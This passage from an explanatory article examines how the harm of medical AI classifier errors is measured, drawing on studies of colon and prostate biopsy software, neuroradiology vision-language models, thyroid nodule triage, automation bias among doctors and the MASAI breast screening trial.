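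Even a missed cancer can prove harmless once the rest of the patient's record is known. Evans and Snead describe a test in which Paige Prostate, a program that looks for cancer in prostate biopsies, missed cancer in five tissue samples. In four cases, another sample from the same patient revealed the cancer. The fifth patient was already under surveillance for a small cancer. A severity matrix would count all five as missed malignancies, but none was likely to change the patient's care much.

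Human errors are often harmless for similar reasons. Evans and Snead cite work by Kronz and colleagues, who found 87 missed lesions when they reviewed prostate biopsies from 3,251 patients. Finding the lesion the first time would definitely have changed the patient's care in 15 cases and might have changed it in another 17.

### What happened when researchers applied the framework

Evans then led a larger test of the idea, reported in *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors* (Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). It studied IGUANA, a program that sorts colon biopsies much as in the example. IGUANA's developers want it to report normal biopsies automatically, so no pathologist would see a slide it wrongly classified as normal. Among 5,054 slides from 2,080 patients, it made this mistake on 220 slides from 164 patients.

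Pathologists first identified what IGUANA had missed on each slide. Clinicians then read the patients' records and used a scale from the Royal College of Pathologists to judge what would have happened if the hospital had relied on IGUANA. They could do this fully for 129 patients, because IGUANA had read all the colon samples from those patients' examinations.

| Harm | What it means | Patients |
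|---|---|---|
| None | No effect on care | 114 (88.4%) |
| Minimal | For example, a delay of less than three months | 10 (7.8%) |
| Minor | For example, a delay of more than three months | 3 (2.3%) |
| Moderate | Moderate illness caused by delay or unnecessary procedures | 1 (0.8%) |
| Major | Severe illness, loss of an organ, or death | 1 (0.8%) |

Patients were most often protected because the program had correctly flagged another of their biopsies, which happened in 40 cases. In 39 cases, the missed finding was a low-risk polyp that the doctor had already removed. In another 18, the finding was too minor to need action, and 10 patients were already getting the right care.

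IGUANA has only two classes, so its benign misclassification rate would ordinarily be 0%. But the review of patients' records found that 88% of patients with a missed abnormality would have been unharmed. A rate calculated from class labels can therefore greatly exaggerate the danger of a program's errors.

The rate can also mislead if it is based on the wrong kinds of harm. Of the 15 patients who would have been harmed, 11 had inflammatory bowel conditions and only one had cancer. Counting only missed cancers as harmful would have overlooked the other patients, most of whom would have been treated late.

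The reassuring 88% figure depends heavily on the patient's other biopsies. When the clinicians judged each slide as if it were the patient's only biopsy, they rated 57.1% of the misses as harmful. Evans and colleagues consider 57.1% inflated, since patients usually have several biopsies. But misses could be harmful more often at hospitals that take fewer biopsies per patient.

The clinicians were also judging hypothetical outcomes. They knew the correct diagnoses, and they left out false alarms because a pathologist would review those slides. With 129 patients, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of patients judged unharmed runs from 82% to 93%. The study shows that this kind of review is feasible, though an independent team should repeat it.

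### Harm without a missed cancer

A disease that isn't cancer can still kill within hours. Meddeb, Rangus and colleagues (2025) took this into account in *Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation*, which compared five AI models with five neuroradiologists, doctors who specialise in images of the brain and spine.

They chose 100 cases from Radiopaedia, a public teaching collection. For each case, the models and the doctors saw between one and four images and a description that averaged nine words. Two raters then decided whether each leading diagnosis could have harmed the patient in one of three ways:

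- **Treatment delay:** the diagnosis missed an urgent condition, such as a stroke or a burst aneurysm (a bulge in an artery).
- **Misclassification:** it called a benign lesion malignant, or the reverse.
- **Overdiagnosis:** it could have led to an unnecessary invasive procedure, or it treated normal anatomy as disease.

The raters agreed fairly well before discussing their differences, with a kappa of 0.64. The results below are percentages of cases.

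| | Wrong diagnosis | Any harm | Treatment delay | Benign–malignant confusion | Overdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroradiologists (average) | 13.8 | 15 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 65 | 28 | 16 | 11 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 76 | 30 | 14 | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77 | 32 | 17 | 14 | 1 |
| OpenAI o1 | 73 | 37 | 16 | 21 | 0 |
| Grok-2-vision | 91 | 45 | 28 | 17 | 0 |

In Meddeb and colleagues' results, delay was the most frequent problem for Gemini, Qwen and Grok, but confusing benign and malignant lesions was more common than delay for o1, Llama and the neuroradiologists. The paper nevertheless describes delay as the models' most frequent problem.

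Delay was still common enough to make a benign–malignant split badly misleading. Gemini made 65 errors, of which 28 were harmful, so its benign misclassification rate was 37/65 = 57%. If the severity matrix had treated only confusions between benign and malignant lesions as harmful, mistaking a stroke for another non-cancerous condition would have counted as harmless, and the rate could have been as high as 54/65 = 83%.

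The neuroradiologists gave more harmful diagnoses (15%) than wrong ones (13.8%). This may be because the raters judged some diagnoses harmful that were close enough to count as correct, or because the two percentages were calculated differently. Either way, hardly any of the doctors' errors seem to have been harmless. Their benign misclassification rate would therefore be close to zero, far worse than any model's, even though they would have harmed about half as many patients as the best model.

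Meddeb and colleagues tested the models in January and February 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The raters knew whether each answer came from a person or AI, and they judged possible harm without following any patients. The three categories are still a useful addition to a severity matrix, especially in emergency care.

### The harm done by false alarms

False alarms can also do serious harm. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Thyroid Nodule Management With Artificial Intelligence*, cite earlier work in which some patients with benign thyroid lumps had part or all of the thyroid removed unnecessarily. Loss of an organ counts as major harm on the scale the IGUANA reviewers used.

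Ni and colleagues tested whether a program could prevent unnecessary needle biopsies, in which a doctor draws cells from a lump through a thin needle. They collected ultrasound images of 4,572 thyroid lumps from two Chinese hospitals. Radiologists had found them all suspicious enough to biopsy, but 3,134 (68.5%) turned out to be benign. The program correctly identified 2,719 of the benign lumps. It also misclassified 123 of the 1,438 cancers as benign.

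The study reports an "error classification rate" of 4.3%, which readers could easily mistake for a miss rate or a benign misclassification rate. Its formula is

error classification rate = malignant lumps called benign ÷ all lumps called benign = 123 ÷ 2,842.

The benign misclassification rate is the chance that a lump is cancerous when the program has called it benign. The miss rate, 123/1,438 = 8.6%, is the chance that the program calls a cancer benign. One rate can rise while the other falls, as happens when we group the lumps by how suspicious they looked on ultrasound.

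| Suspicion on ultrasound | Cancers | Cancers called benign | All lumps called benign | Miss rate | Error classification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 657 | 77 | 2,587 | 11.7% | 3.0% |
| Intermediate | 528 | 28 | 165 | 5.3% | 17.0% |
| High | 253 | 18 | 90 | 7.1% | 20.0% |
| All | 1,438 | 123 | 2,842 | 8.6% | 4.3% |

The program missed the largest share of cancers among the low-suspicion lumps, where its error classification rate was lowest. Most lumps in that group were benign, so the many correct answers kept the rate low despite the missed cancers. Ni and colleagues suggest longer gaps between check-ups for these patients. That is reasonable for any one patient, whose risk is about 3%, but 77 of the 123 missed cancers were in this group.

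The overall error classification rate also depends on the mix of patients. If only 10% of the lumps had been malignant and the program had recognised each kind as accurately as it did here, the rate would have been about 1.1%.

Ni and colleagues also report that the program would cut the rate of unnecessary biopsies, defined as the share of biopsies performed on benign lumps, from 68.5% to 9.1%. By that definition, the rate would fall to 24%, because doctors using the program would have performed 1,730 biopsies, 415 of them on benign lumps. The 9.1% figure comes from dividing 415 by all 4,572 lumps, including those that no longer needed a biopsy. The fall from 3,134 unnecessary biopsies to 415 is still very large.

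For each cancer it missed, the program would have spared about 22 people an unnecessary biopsy. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people whose cancers were missed. All 123 had papillary carcinoma, which usually grows slowly, and 70 had microcarcinomas, a very small form. None of the cancers had spread to distant organs, but 25 had grown beyond the thyroid and 23 had reached nearby lymph nodes, so the misses cannot all be called harmless.

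Ni and colleagues recommend regular monitoring for everyone whose lump the program classifies as benign. The safety of their approach would therefore depend largely on patients coming back. Their study used only past cases in which every patient had a biopsy, so it couldn't test whether patients would return.

### Do doctors catch the program's mistakes?

Experiments suggest that doctors catch some of a program's dangerous errors and follow others, though developers often expect doctors to catch them. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, AI feedback raised the accuracy of people interpreting X-rays by 13.4 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

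False alarms from AI can also sway inexperienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on scans of blood vessels in the brain. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers gave 19 unremarkable ratings both with and without the false alarms.

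Misleading reassurance is more dangerous. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. In the malignant cases, junior trainees chose the right next step 92% of the time when the estimate was sound and 48% when it was misleading. Senior trainees scored 88% and 96%, a difference that could be due to chance. Each percentage comes from about 25 answers, and the trainees saw no images, so the effect in a real clinic could be quite different.

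A program can help doctors overall and still lead some of them into serious mistakes. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists examined 115 slides of throat tissue with and without AI. Their sensitivity for invasive cancer rose from 82.7% to 88.8% with AI assistance. They still missed cancer in 35 of 312 assisted readings, and the AI had also missed it in 19 of those 35 readings. In five of the 19, the pathologist had found the cancer when working alone.

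The program had marked its predictions on those slides as low-confidence. The less experienced pathologists followed them anyway, despite written instructions and a video tutorial. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up warning for such cases but haven't yet tested it.

Doctors can also be too suspicious of a program. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) had four radiologists check mammograms from 220 women after either an AI or another radiologist had marked suspicious areas. After accounting for whether the first opinion was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI, mainly because the four radiologists were better at rejecting the AI's false alarms than the other radiologist's.

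Second readers corrected 193 of the 394 false alarms (49%) made by AI and human first readers, but only 20 of the 52 cancers those readers missed (38%). They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, so the number of missed cancers fell only from 52 to 45. A doctor's review is therefore weak grounds for calling a missed cancer harmless.

Second readers scrutinized cases more closely when the AI read first, but not enough to make up for its extra false alarms. Final decisions were 80.8% accurate when the AI read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. Sossavi and colleagues estimate that in ordinary screening, 208 of every 1,000 women would be called back if the AI read first, compared with 168 if a radiologist did.

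Doctors may also have legal reasons to follow a program. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with a program could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A hospital that relies on doctors to overrule dangerous predictions should make sure they feel free to do so.

Much less evidence comes from real clinics. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* reviewed 11 prospective studies, only one of which reported how dermatologists performed with AI assistance.

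### An early check or a test of safety?

The best argument for the benign misclassification rate is that developers can calculate it before a classifier affects any patients. A developer with ten versions of a classifier can calculate all ten rates in minutes and discard any version whose errors are mostly dangerous. Developers can't use trials for this because each one takes years.

The Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast screening shows how much work a trial requires. It enrolled about 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022 and counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the result in January 2026. By then, developers would usually have replaced the software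 several times.

Without an early check, many products would likely have no evidence about harm. Evans and Snead cite a review in which van Leeuwen and colleagues found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of 100 radiology AI products approved for sale in Europe. Only 18 had studies that went beyond the product's own accuracy to its effect on doctors' diagnoses, treatment or patients.

The argument for relying only on patient outcomes is that the rate leaves out most of what determines whether an error harms the patient. It is calculated from the program's predictions, but harm also depends on the doctor's response, other tests and the course of the disease. Whether the IGUANA reviewers judged most misses harmless or harmful depended on whether they considered the patient's other biopsies.

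Outcomes can also show benefits that don't appear in a table of errors. In the MASAI trial, the AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. Women in the AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, compared with 1.76 in the standard screening group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the AI group's rate was not worse by more than the 20% margin the researchers had set in advance. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group, and specificity was 98.5% in both.

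Even this trial didn't show whether AI-supported screening saves lives. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that it found more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0) but did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. Some of the extra cancers might never have made the women ill, so finding them could have led to unnecessary treatment.

The argument for judging a program by patient outcomes is stronger when a hospital is deciding whether to let the program act on its own. It is a weaker reason to ignore the rate during development, when the developer needs some way to choose between versions. Between those stages, a review like the one for IGUANA is practical. Clinicians can read the patient records behind the errors rated harmless in the severity matrix and correct the matrix where it is wrong.
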